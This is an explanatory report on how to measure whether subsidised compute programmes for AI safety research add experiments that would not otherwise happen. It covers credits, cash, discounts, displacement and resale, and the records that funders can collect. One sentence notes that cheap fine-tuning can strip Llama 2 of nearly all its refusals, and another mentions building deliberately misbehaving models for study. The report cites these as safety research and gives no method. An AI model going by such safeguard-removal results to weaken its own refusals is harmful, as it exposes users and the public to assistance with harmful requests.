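# Measuring additionality of subsidised compute programmes for AI safety research

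## Subsidised compute for safety researchers and the question of additionality

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Much of it relies on experiments run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Large AI companies own or lease GPUs in bulk, but researchers at universities and nonprofits often have to rent them by the hour. Governments, charities and AI companies now run subsidised compute programmes that pay part or all of the bill for some of these researchers. "Compute" means computing power and the time spent using it.

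A subsidised compute programme can fail without anyone noticing. If a researcher would have rented the same chips out of an existing grant, the subsidy saves her money but adds no computing to safety research. Additionality is the activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same researcher would have done had she received nothing.

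### Why safety research needs compute

A researcher who wants to know how easily users can talk a language model into giving instructions for a crime might send it thousands of prompts and score the replies. If a company sells access to the model, it charges her for the text she sends and receives. If the developer has published the model openly, she can run it herself on rented GPUs. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually have to run it themselves, because they need to record what happens inside it.

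Hardware costs begin before the first experiment. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes of memory. An A100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, holds at most 80 gigabytes. A researcher therefore needs two A100s just to load the model, and several more to retrain it, as researchers do when they build a model that misbehaves by design so they can study it.

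The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, argues that these costs keep many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. Ellen Zegura of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made a similar case for academic AI research in general. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Zegura accepts that the agency cannot afford the most powerful computing, but says researchers must stay "in shooting distance" of it, or they have no path from testing an idea to trying it at scale.

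Researchers' need for subsidised compute varies, though. CAIS has supported work by Pranav Gade and colleagues showing that a few hundred dollars is enough to strip Meta's Llama 2 model of nearly all its refusals to follow harmful instructions. A university group could probably have found that sum without a subsidy. Other safety research is mostly mathematics and needs hardly any GPUs. A subsidy is most likely to add something when an experiment costs more than the researcher could otherwise raise, but programmes also fund work that costs less.

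### The forms a subsidy takes

CAIS offers free time on a shared cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, with a support team. Running continuously, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. CAIS accepts new outside applications only from researchers who hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Under CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, the lead investigator on an approved project can add four collaborators at the outset, and the group can use as many GPU-hours as the queue allows for one or two four-month periods. The queueing software favours small jobs, and jobs longer than 48 hours need staff approval. Because CAIS does not allocate a set number of GPU-hours, a project's use cannot be compared with an amount awarded.

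Cloud credits, by contrast, are a prepaid balance that the holder can spend only on a given provider's computing or models, so their size is known from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offers them through an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's backers awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. At the launch in July 2025, the UK government announced that Amazon's cloud business would contribute up to £5 million of credits. Independent teams and researchers at any university, start-up or nonprofit in the world could apply. According to AISI's *How to apply*, each award could combine cash, credits and expert help to suit the project. AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but now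 says a similar programme this year is unlikely.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, pools support from 14 federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits, NVIDIA pledged $24 million of time on its own cloud platform, and another partner promised a million GPU-hours. Applicants must be US-based researchers or educators at US institutions, and awards last twelve months. Safety is a small part of the programme. One of the thirteen focus areas in *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, covers AI safety together with reliability, security and privacy. NSF is now moving the pilot to a permanent operations centre, and in September 2026 it put the number of projects at more than 800, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research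 Resource*. Measuring what NAIRR has added to safety research requires first identifying the safety projects within that total.

Some credits can be spent only on a company's own models, and these awards tend to be small. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000, valid for twelve months, and is especially interested in applicants with limited money and institutional backing. Anthropic normally gives $1,000 to successful applicants working on safety topics it considers a priority. Its staff review applications once a month, and the company reminds applicants in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) that they can buy credits while they wait. Some recipients will therefore have been paying customers a few weeks before the award, and would presumably have gone on paying without it. OpenAI has separately promised the NAIRR pilot up to $1 million in model credits for research on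 safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

Fellowships include compute in a temporary job. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months, and currently provides about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over a full fellowship. The stipend is $3,850 a week in the listing for the 2026 cohorts, so the compute budget is close to the fellow's pay. Fellows need permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, but they do not need a doctorate or earlier experience in machine learning. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, mentoring, model credits and "compute support" of unstated size. It is open to people from a range of fields, including social science and cybersecurity.

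NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* for its 2026 academic grants, which includes safety among its themes, offers to donate up to two DGX Spark computers, small machines for AI work, to a winner. Only full-time faculty at institutions that train doctoral students can apply. The same call also offers up to 30,000 GPU-hours on the H100, the successor to the A100. Winners can use at most eight GPUs at once, and the hours expire after six months. A winner would have to run all eight for about 156 of the roughly 182 days to use the full amount, so some of the hours will probably go unused.

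In October 2026, NVIDIA made a much larger pledge of $50 million a year for five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The pledge covers computing time, not hardware, and NVIDIA will pay UK cloud companies to provide it. Most of the compute is for the wider UK safety and security research community, and a share will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. NVIDIA has not yet settled the providers or the commercial terms, so nobody can yet work out how many GPU-hours the money will buy. Each year's $50 million would buy 25 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour, but only 10 million at $5.

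### One researcher and $10,000

Suppose a researcher who studies deception in language models receives $10,000 of cloud credits. Without them, she would have spent $6,000 from a university grant renting GPUs from the same cloud company and run a smaller version of her study. That smaller study is the counterfactual, or what she would have done without the subsidy.

A researcher who would have spent $6,000 on compute for a study receives $10,000 in credits. She spends all the credits on the study and keeps her $6,000. Her project now uses $10,000 of compute instead of $6,000, so the subsidy has added $4,000. The other $6,000 is displacement, meaning subsidised compute that replaces compute she would have bought or obtained elsewhere. If the programme reported "$10,000 of safety research supported", the figure would be accurate but would overstate the programme's effect by a factor of two and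 a half.

How much the credits add depends largely on what happens to the money she saved. If she spends it on GPUs for the same project, the project uses $16,000 of compute and the whole $10,000 is additional. If she hires a research assistant with it, the added compute is still $4,000, but safety research also gains an assistant, which a count of GPU-hours would not include. If the university takes the money back for something else, safety research gains only the $4,000 of compute.

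Diversion is any use of subsidised compute outside the approved project, whether through resale or off-purpose use. Resale is passing credits, accounts or computing time to someone else for payment, as when a researcher sells $2,000 of her credits to a start-up. Off-purpose use is a researcher's own use of the compute for unapproved work, such as a consulting job. Off-purpose use need not be dishonest. For instance, CAIS rules out work that improves models' general capabilities, but a safety project can gradually drift into such work.

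Either way, $8,000 of compute now reaches the safety project. She would have bought $6,000 of it herself, so the subsidy has added only $2,000. Diverting a fifth of the award halved what the subsidy added, because the whole loss came out of the compute she would not have bought herself.

A programme can also cause wider displacement, which is the compute or funding that people outside it lose because of it. In November 2025 Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, told investors that "the clouds are sold out" (quoted in the same FedScoop article as Zegura). In a market like that, a GPU-hour given to one researcher may well be an hour that someone else wanted to rent. Safety research still gains if that other user was building a shopping assistant, but if it was another safety group, the field gains less than the recipient's records would indicate.

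### More compute, more research, different research

So far the example has covered only compute, which is an input. A subsidy can also change output (how much research gets done, or how good it is) and behaviour (here, what the researcher chooses to study).

The distinction comes from the literature on government subsidies for research and development (R&D) in private firms. Economists first studied inputs, asking whether a firm that receives a dollar for R&D spends a dollar more or cuts its own R&D budget. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of such studies and found mixed results. Other evaluators looked at outputs such as patents and new products. *What Difference Does It Make?* (Buisseret, Cameron and Georghiou, 1995) added "behavioural additionality", a change in the way a firm goes about its R&D that can be traced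 to the policy. This covers how a firm works as well as what it works on, so it is broader than the change of topic that matters most for safety compute.

The categories apply to safety researchers more easily than the findings do. A firm has revenue and a commercial reason to do R&D even without state support, so there is plenty of private spending for a subsidy to displace. A well-funded professor is closer to that position than a doctoral student with no research budget, who has almost no spending to displace.

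A subsidy's effect on research inputs can differ from its effect on outputs. The researcher with $4,000 of extra compute might test her finding on ten models instead of four and discover that it holds on only half of them, which would make for a better paper. Or she might rerun the same test with more prompts and learn nothing new. If she hired the assistant, her output may have grown by more than the extra compute can explain.

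Behaviour is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the conditions attached to an award can steer research even when the award only replaces compute the researcher would have used anyway. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and the fellows choose among them. NVIDIA's academic call requires projects to use its own models wherever possible, or else to make extensive use of its software. A researcher who would have used the same number of GPU-hours on another safety question, with another company's tools, adds no compute to the field but moves its agenda a little towards the donor's. Whether that is a benefit depends on the relative importance of the two questions, which GPU-hours don't measure.

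### Who needs the answer, and for what

Funders need an estimate of additionality when they choose between giving compute and giving cash, a choice AISI could make award by award. For the researcher in the example, the first $6,000 of credits is nearly as good as cash, since it frees $6,000 she would have spent on compute. She must spend the remaining $4,000 on computing or lose it. If the funder had given her $10,000 in cash, she might have spent $1,000 on extra GPUs and the rest on salaries. Credits would then add more compute, but cash might still add more research if her group was short of people. A cloud company may also be more willing to give $10,000 of credits than $10,000 in cash, so the funder's real alternative to the credits may be a smaller sum of cash.

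Donors need a measure of additionality to decide which programme to back and whom it should admit. On its application form, CAIS says it hopes the cluster will allow "novel lines of research which would otherwise be infeasible", which is a claim of additionality. Yet its current entry rule selects people who have already won a grant. Some of them could perhaps have paid for GPUs out of that grant, though others may have grants that leave no money for computing. OpenAI, by contrast, prefers applicants with little money, who have less spending of their own to displace, but its awards of $1,000 each cannot fund an expensive experiment.

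Because taxpayers partly fund NAIRR and the Alignment Project, public auditors have to establish whether the compute went to the approved work and whether the public got anything it would not have had anyway. Ordinary grant controls help much more with the first question. AISI pays its cash grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on milestones, which gives auditors decent evidence that the work took place. But the reports cannot show whether the team would have done the same work with its own money. To judge that, auditors need to know what the team had planned and could afford before the award, and the best time to ask is before any support is promised. NVIDIA and its British partners have not yet settled their terms, so they could write that early check into their agreement.

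## Setting up the account: what the subsidy adds and what it replaces

In the example of the $10,000 credit, the evaluator knew what the researcher would otherwise have spent. Evaluators of a programme with fifty recipients seldom know that about any of them. They must also decide what to compare each award with, which unit to count in, how long to count for, and whose research to include. Two careful evaluators who make different choices can report very different additionality for the same award.

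### Choices that fix the answer

The usual counterfactual is no programme at all. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a now withdrawn British manual for housing and regeneration projects, calls this the reference case and distinguishes it from the situation before a project began. In its example, an area starts with 8,000 jobs and has 20,000 ten years later. If employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the project added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would have fallen to 5,000, the project added 15,000. Comparing a lab's GPU use before and after a subsidy can likewise overstate or understate what the subsidy added. A lab that had just won a large grant was going to use more GPUs anyway, while a lab whose grant was ending might have stopped running experiments.

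The alternative to a proposed subsidy is sometimes a smaller programme or a different kind of support. Officials following HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, should shortlist the cheapest acceptable version of a proposal alongside business as usual. A funder that already gives 30,000 GPU-hours a year and is considering 100,000 needs to know what the extra 70,000 would add. A funder choosing between credits and a grant should compare the credits with cash of equal value. The credits may add no more compute than the cash would, even if they add plenty compared with no support.

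GPU-hours are a steadier unit than dollars, but an H100 does more work in an hour than an A100, so evaluators should convert both to one type before adding them up. Model credits are harder to measure because the company bills by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and token prices fall fast. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. A $1,000 credit that lasts twelve months may therefore buy much more text in its last month than in its first, so evaluators would do better to count tokens on a named model.

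The measurement period matters because some awards only bring work forward. Suppose recipients run 47,000 extra GPU-hours of safety experiments in the award year, but without the award would have run 12,000 of them a year later, when a new grant came in. The programme added 47,000 hours over one year and 35,000 over two. The Homes and Communities Agency counts earlier activity as a form of additionality, and in AI a result that arrives a year sooner may well be more useful. But evaluators should report work brought forward separately from additional work, because they are different benefits.

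The account also depends on whose research counts. HM Treasury limits appraisals to costs and benefits for UK residents, with an exception for overseas aid. AISI's fund accepts teams from anywhere, so under that rule only the benefits to UK residents would count for a study in Toronto. A charity would probably count the whole study. The same problem arises within a single lab. If a professor receives free hours and gives the GPU time she had already paid for to a colleague working on another safety problem, the free hours replace compute on her project, but the lab does more safety research. The lab is usually the better unit to measure because money and machines move easily within it.

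### An award of 100,000 GPU-hours

An example programme spends $250,000 on 100,000 GPU-hours, or $2.50 an hour, for a group of safety labs. The counterfactual is no programme, the period is one year, and only the labs' own safety research counts.

Suppose the labs leave 5,000 of their 100,000 subsidised hours unused and divert 8,000, so that 87,000 reach the approved projects. The labs also buy 20,000 hours with their own money and get 5,000 free from university clusters and other donors, which brings the total to 112,000 hours of safety research. Without the programme they would have bought 50,000 hours and got 15,000 free, for a total of 65,000. The programme therefore added 47,000 hours.

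Evaluators can reach the same figure by sorting the awarded hours into five categories:

hours awarded = displaced purchases + displaced free compute + unused + diverted + additional safety hours

| Category | GPU-hours | Value at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Displaced purchases (50,000 − 20,000) | 30,000 | $75,000 |
| Displaced free compute (15,000 − 5,000) | 10,000 | $25,000 |
| Unused | 5,000 | $12,500 |
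| Diverted | 8,000 | $20,000 |
| Additional safety hours | 47,000 | $117,500 |
| Awarded | 100,000 | $250,000 |

The additionality rate is the additional safety hours divided by the hours awarded, in this case 47%. Each additional hour cost the programme $250,000 ÷ 47,000, or $5.32, more than twice the market price.

The sum works only if each hour falls into one category. An hour that a recipient diverts to a consulting job counts as diversion even if they would otherwise have rented a GPU for that job, because displacement covers only compute for safety research. If recipients say that 40% of the compute replaced compute they would have had anyway, an evaluator needs to know which total they mean. If they mean 40% of the hours awarded, 47,000 hours are additional, but if they mean 40% of the 87,000 hours that reached the projects, 52,200 are.

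Displaced purchases can be negative. If a lab gets a promising result with the free hours and rents more GPUs to pursue it, it may buy more compute than it would have without the award. The additionality rate can then exceed 100%.

The provider's records give the hours awarded and the hours unused, but displacement is not measured directly, and the result is sensitive to it. If displaced purchases were 20,000 hours, the additionality rate would be 57% and each additional hour would cost $4.39. At 40,000 hours, the rate would be 37% and the cost $6.76. The Homes and Communities Agency preferred to estimate displacement with a purpose-built survey or model. It accepted figures from earlier evaluations if the analyst allowed for differences between the projects, but rejected default values adopted without thought. Its guide also uses the terms differently, with "deadweight" meaning what would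 have happened anyway and "displacement" meaning output lost elsewhere in the target area, which is closer to wider displacement.

Contract terms change the cost but not the rate. The $5.32 figure is based on the programme paying for all 100,000 hours in advance. If the provider charges only for hours used, the bill falls to $237,500 and the cost per additional hour falls to $5.05.

### Where the saved $75,000 goes

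The 30,000 displaced hours saved the labs $75,000. This saving resembles what HM Treasury calls an economic transfer, in which the payer loses what the recipient gains and society is no better or worse off until the money has further effects. The effects on safety research depend on what the labs do with the money.

Suppose they put $50,000 towards a research engineer for their safety projects, and their universities take back the other $25,000. Safety research has then gained $117,500 of compute and $50,000 of staff time, which together equal 67% of what the programme spent. That share would have been 77% if the whole $75,000 had gone into safety salaries, and 47% if the universities had taken all of it. A programme with low additionality in compute may therefore still have added a good deal of research.

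Any savings that the labs spend on more GPUs for safety research raise their purchases and so reduce displaced purchases. The account therefore already includes these savings, and adding them again would count them twice. The labs save no money from the 10,000 hours of displaced free compute. Those hours go back to whoever offered them, and if another safety group uses them, the gain belongs in an estimate for the whole field.

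A short-staffed lab may gain more from the engineer than from the GPUs, so evaluators should report the two gains separately before adding them.

### When a credit works like cash

How much a lab saves depends on the size of the credit relative to what the lab wants to spend on compute. The economist Herman Southworth worked out the principle for food subsidies in 1945. Economists still apply it to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, which gives poor American households a balance they can spend only on groceries. *SNAP and Food Consumption* (Hoynes, McGranahan and Schanzenbach, 2015) explains that the benefit works like cash if the household, given the same sum in cash, would spend at least that much on food. A household that spent $400 on groceries before receiving $200 in benefits can use the benefits first and keep $200 of its own money for rent.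 Economists call money fungible when a dollar from one source can replace a dollar from another like this.

A lab with a budget of $200,000 might prefer to spend 20% of its total resources on compute, whatever the total. Without a subsidy, it spends $40,000 on compute and $160,000 on everything else. A $30,000 compute credit raises its resources to $230,000, and 20% of that is $46,000. The lab uses the credit, adds $16,000 of its own money and moves the $24,000 it has saved into salaries and other costs. The credit adds only $6,000 of compute, the same as $30,000 in cash would.

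A $100,000 credit is too large to have the same effect as $100,000 in cash. With the cash, the lab would have $300,000 and would spend $60,000 of it on compute. With the credit, it cannot use less than $100,000 of compute unless it wastes or sells some. It uses the whole credit and stops buying compute with its own money, which frees $40,000.

| Support | Compute used | Everything else | Compute added |
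|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $40,000 | $160,000 | – |
| $30,000 in credits or cash | $46,000 | $184,000 | $6,000 |
| $100,000 in credits | $100,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 in cash | $60,000 | $240,000 | $20,000 |

For a lab with a $200,000 budget that spends 20% of its resources on compute, a compute credit works like cash up to $50,000, the amount the lab would spend on compute if it had $250,000 in cash. In general, if a lab's budget is Y and it spends a share s on compute, this threshold is sY/(1 − s). Up to the threshold, each dollar of credit adds only s dollars of compute, or 20 cents for this lab. Each dollar beyond it adds a full dollar of compute, because the lab has no compute purchases left to displace.

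The amount of compute a credit adds depends on the counterfactual. The $100,000 credit adds $60,000 of compute compared with no subsidy, $54,000 compared with a $30,000 credit, and $40,000 compared with a cash grant of the same size. The $30,000 credit adds nothing compared with a cash grant of the same size.

Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, note that economists have traditionally preferred cash, since a recipient with cash can buy what the donor would have given and may prefer something else. They call a good "overprovided" when the recipient gets more of it than he would have bought with the cash, and explain that a donor may intend this. A compute funder, for example, may believe that labs run their experiments on too small a scale. But the lab knows its own bottlenecks, and in the example it would have spent $40,000 of the $100,000 differently, so the funder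 has to be fairly sure that the extra compute is a better use of that money.

The funder needs less confidence if the choice is between $100,000 in credits and $50,000 in cash, as it may be for a cloud company. The lab would have $200,000 for everything else either way, but it would have $100,000 of compute with the credits and only $50,000 with the cash. It is therefore better off with the credits, even though it would have preferred $100,000 in cash.

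All this assumes that a lab can buy as much compute as it likes at the market price. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, argue that academic supercomputers have few direct substitutes and that researchers often cannot split a large simulation between machines, so recipients have little compute of their own to displace. They contrast this with Jacob and Lefgren's finding that grants from the US National Institutes of Health raised researchers' output only slightly, which is consistent with unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere. Safety researchers who need eight GPUs for a week can rent them, which makes them more like the grant applicants, while a project that needs hundreds of linked GPUs for a month is closer to the supercomputer users.

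### Do recipients really treat credits like cash?

The evidence on food benefits is mixed. Early studies compared households on food stamps with similar households not on them, and in the median study a dollar of stamps raised food spending 3.8 times as much as a dollar of cash. Hoynes and colleagues distrust that result because people who want to spend more on food are more likely to enrol. They put more weight on experiments from the early 1990s, in which the US Department of Agriculture paid some recipients in cash. Households that stayed on stamps spent only about 5% more on food than those paid in cash. Schanzenbach later traced the difference to households whose benefits exceeded what they wanted to spend on food, as Southworth's model predicts.

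Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009), in *Consumption Responses to In-Kind Transfers*, reached a similar conclusion from the rollout of food stamps across some 3,000 counties between 1961 and 1975. Households spent less of their own money on food but more on food overall, and they responded to a dollar of stamps much as they did to a dollar of cash.

The main challenge comes from *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018), which followed the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of an American grocery chain. Each dollar of benefits raised grocery spending by 50 to 60 cents, while a dollar of cash raised it by no more than 10 cents. The gap remained even among households that had been spending more on groceries than they later received in benefits. Hastings and Shapiro attribute it to mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to where it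 came from. The study covers customers of only one chain, but its estimates are far more precise than those from the rollout, whose margins of error were wide enough to hide a substantial difference. An analysis of emergency benefits during the pandemic, summarised in the Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, also found an increase of about 50 cents per dollar of benefits.

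If labs behaved like those shoppers, the $30,000 credit would add $15,000 to $18,000 of compute instead of $6,000. We can't assume this range applies to labs, because a lab manager may be less prone to mental accounting than a family buying groceries. But grant rules can also stop a lab from moving its savings elsewhere. A grant may set aside $40,000 for compute and forbid the lab to spend it on salaries, so the lab must either spend the savings on more compute or return them. For labs with budgets like that, an estimate of 20 cents of added compute per dollar of credit is probably too low. The rules of each grant are a better guide than the food studies.

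### The incentive to resell

Southworth's model assumes that recipients cannot sell the benefit. Currie and Gahvari point out that if they can, the benefit is effectively cash. If the lab with $100,000 in credits finds a buyer at full price, it sells $40,000 of them and ends up with $60,000 of compute and $240,000 for everything else, the same split it would have chosen with cash. The additional compute falls from $60,000 to $20,000.

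A buyer would normally want a discount because the provider might cancel the account, but the lab would still gain from selling some of its credits. If its preference for a 20% share takes the form economists call Cobb-Douglas, the last dollar of credit is worth (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × ($200,000 ÷ $100,000), or 50 cents in cash, so it would consider any offer above that. At 70 cents, it would sell about $22,900 of credits for $16,000 in cash and keep $77,100, and the additional compute would fall to about $37,100.

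A lab with a $30,000 credit has no such reason to sell. It wants $46,000 of compute anyway, so each dollar of credit it sold for 70 cents would cost a full dollar to replace. Selling becomes tempting at the point where a credit stops working like cash. An award that is large relative to the recipient's budget therefore adds the most compute if the recipient uses it, but is also the one the recipient would most like to sell. A doctoral student with no research budget, for instance, may have far more use for $5,000 in cash than for $5,000 of GPU time.

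The reasoning also treats a lab as one person with one budget. A member who can sell the credits and keep the money gains from selling even a small award that the lab badly needs. The size of an award is therefore only a partial guide to the risk of resale.

### Percentage discounts

A lab that receives a free block of compute hours and uses more than that still pays the usual price for each additional hour. A percentage discount lowers the price of every hour, including hours the lab would not otherwise have bought, which gives the lab a reason to run larger experiments.

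A discount can add much more compute than a free credit that costs the programme the same amount. At $2.50 an hour, the lab's $40,000 buys 16,000 GPU-hours. With a 50% discount, if the lab still spends 20% of its own budget on compute, the same $40,000 buys 32,000 hours. The programme pays the other $40,000 and adds 16,000 hours, worth $40,000 at full price. A free credit of $40,000 would have added only $8,000 of compute, because the lab would have spent most of its savings on other things.

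That result depends on the lab's price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which its use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is exactly one, the lab's own spending on compute stays the same. Below one, use rises by too little to make up for the lower price, so the lab spends less of its own money and the discount displaces some purchases. Above one, the lab spends more of its own money than before. For a discount d and a constant elasticity e, the lab's own spending is multiplied by (1 − d) to the power (1 − e). With a 50% discount:

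| Elasticity | Hours used | Lab's own spending | Programme's payment | Hours added | Additionality rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 22,600 | $28,300 | $28,300 | 6,600 | 59% |
| 1 | 32,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 16,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45,300 | $56,600 | $56,600 | 29,300 | 129% |

To keep these rates comparable with those for free hours, the hours awarded are the programme's payment divided by the full price of $2.50.

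The best figures on elasticity come from commercial customers of language models, who buy tokens rather than GPU time. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 1.1 for a single seller, using daily price differences between companies selling the same open model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. At that elasticity, customers would spend about 8% more of their own money with a seller that halved its price. But some of the extra use comes from customers switching from other sellers, and some from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheaper seller automatically. They therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller in the short run, though larger over several years as firms find new uses for the models.

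A provider that looked only at its own sales could easily mistake switching for additional research. In July and August 2026, OpenAI sold two new models, Terra and Luna, through OpenRouter at discounts that reached 60% and 90%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. At those prices, customers spent roughly 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna as before. Some growth was likely anyway, since the models were less than three weeks old, but Sol, a sister model launched on the same day, grew by only 11% at full price. The two discounted models gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic, about three quarters of it from rival companies. Total use was growing too, so the number of tokens that customers switched can't be worked out from market shares. But if a safety lab moved from a rival's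 model to a discounted one, that would be displacement, even though OpenAI would record it as growth.

Demand also differs between buyers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, described demand as inelastic overall but found hobbyists and developers very sensitive to cost. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, an older study by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, found demand extremely inelastic for bought and rented servers and modestly elastic for public cloud computing. Safety researchers probably differ as much as these customers do. One who needs 500 test runs to finish a paper will buy 500 whether or not the price falls, while one who is retraining models at several sizes may add a larger model if it does.

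Discounts also carry a resale risk. A lab that pays $1.25 for an hour with a market price of $2.50 can resell it for $2, keep 75 cents, and repeat the trade as long as the programme keeps paying. A cap on discounted hours limits the loss, but a low cap removes the discount's advantage. If a lab that buys more than 10,000 hours gets half price on only the first 10,000, it still pays full price for the last hour it buys. The discount then works like a $12,500 cash gift and adds about 1,000 hours. The cap has to exceed what the lab would have bought anyway, so the programme needs to know that figure before it sets the terms. No cap will help a researcher who has no money for compute, because she cannot pay her half of the bill.

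## Records and tests before compute is awarded

Evidence of what a lab would have bought without the subsidy is available when the lab applies but hard to reconstruct a year later. Funders can use it to estimate displacement after the award, or to reject applicants who would have run the same experiments anyway. Rejecting these applicants is the harder task, and carbon-offset regulators who tried similar screening had poor results in at least one well-studied case.

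### What to record

Published papers rarely reveal how much compute a lab used before an award. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and found that only 16.5% stated how many GPUs the work had used. It also surveyed first authors and, for 140 papers, compared their answers with the published figure. Of these papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they stated and 15% had used fewer. Some authors had left experiments out of the paper, and others had used several clusters but described only one.

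A programme therefore has to collect its own baseline, from every applicant and before it decides:

| Record | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought in the past two years | Invoices or cloud bills for the whole lab | Displaced purchases |
| Access to university clusters | Quota, hours used, GPU type, usual wait | Displaced free compute |
| Other credits, held or applied for | Award letters, application dates, expiry dates | Displaced free compute and overlapping awards |
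| Plan if refused | Experiments, GPU-hours, source of money, start date | The counterfactual |
| Consent to follow-up, even if refused | Signed agreement and a lasting contact address | Comparison with recipients |

Invoices alone would give a misleading picture of the compute an applicant already uses. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They typically used their university's own machines. An award to such a researcher may replace a good deal of university compute without displacing any purchases.

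An applicant's other compute credits belong in the record because researchers often combine them. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a guide for applicants, recommends using one award for large training runs, another for prototypes and cloud credits for the rest. Pending applications belong in the record too, since a lab that one programme refuses may get the same hours from another. Expiry dates show how long the alternatives would have lasted. Allen and Taufer (2026) note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the current NSF award behind ACCESS, which allocates time on US research computers, ends in 2027. A US lab's free alternatives may therefore be quite different in two years.

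A lab's plan for what it would do if refused compute should be specific enough to check. A statement such as "The project would be impossible" is of little use. A more useful plan would be "We would test the two smaller models on the university cluster, take four months instead of one, and spend $3,000 from an existing grant." Evaluators can compare this with the grant's budget and, if the programme refuses the lab, with what the lab goes on to do.

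Rejected applicants are often the closest available guide to what recipients would have done without an award, but they have little reason to answer questions after being turned down. A programme should ask all applicants to consent to follow-up questionnaires when they apply, say how many it will send, and promise that the answers won't affect later applications. A small payment may help, such as the $20 gift card Hao and colleagues gave each respondent.

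Existing application forms collect only part of this information. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot asked applicants to estimate the GPU-hours they needed and list the systems they had recently used, and need for the computing was one of six criteria. It did not ask about past spending, other credits or what applicants would do if refused.

More questions make applying more work, and Allen and Taufer point out that this burden is heaviest for researchers whose universities give them little administrative help. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limits the burden by asking for details of other funding only from applicants it is likely to support. A compute programme that did the same would have no baseline for the applicants it rejected. It could instead ask everyone for short answers, which are enough for a $1,000 model credit. For larger awards, it could also request invoices, but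 only from shortlisted applicants, including those who narrowly miss an award.

### Is compute what holds the applicant back?

In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States on this question. Its contact list had 27,172 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people in industry (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, about 1.7% of the list, so people with strong views on compute may be overrepresented. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

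Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

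Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project worried more about future access and had more often changed their plans because of a shortage. Academics who had used the most GPU-hours were the most worried. Heavier users also more often made compute their first budget priority, according to CSET's longer report.

Free hours would not necessarily add the most for heavy users, because an award could displace compute they already have. Light users may report no shortage because they have avoided the topics that would create one. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A subsidy might lead such a researcher to a different research question, which a survey about current shortages would not predict.

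The CSET survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and newer evidence suggests more frustration. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. But the team recruited through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, and people short of GPUs were probably more likely to respond.

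Neither survey reports separately on safety researchers, who can face different obstacles. Safety testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) complain about the computing cost of large tests. They also describe having days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They say they share one connection to the model with other testers, with a limit on how much they can send that more GPU-hours would not lift.

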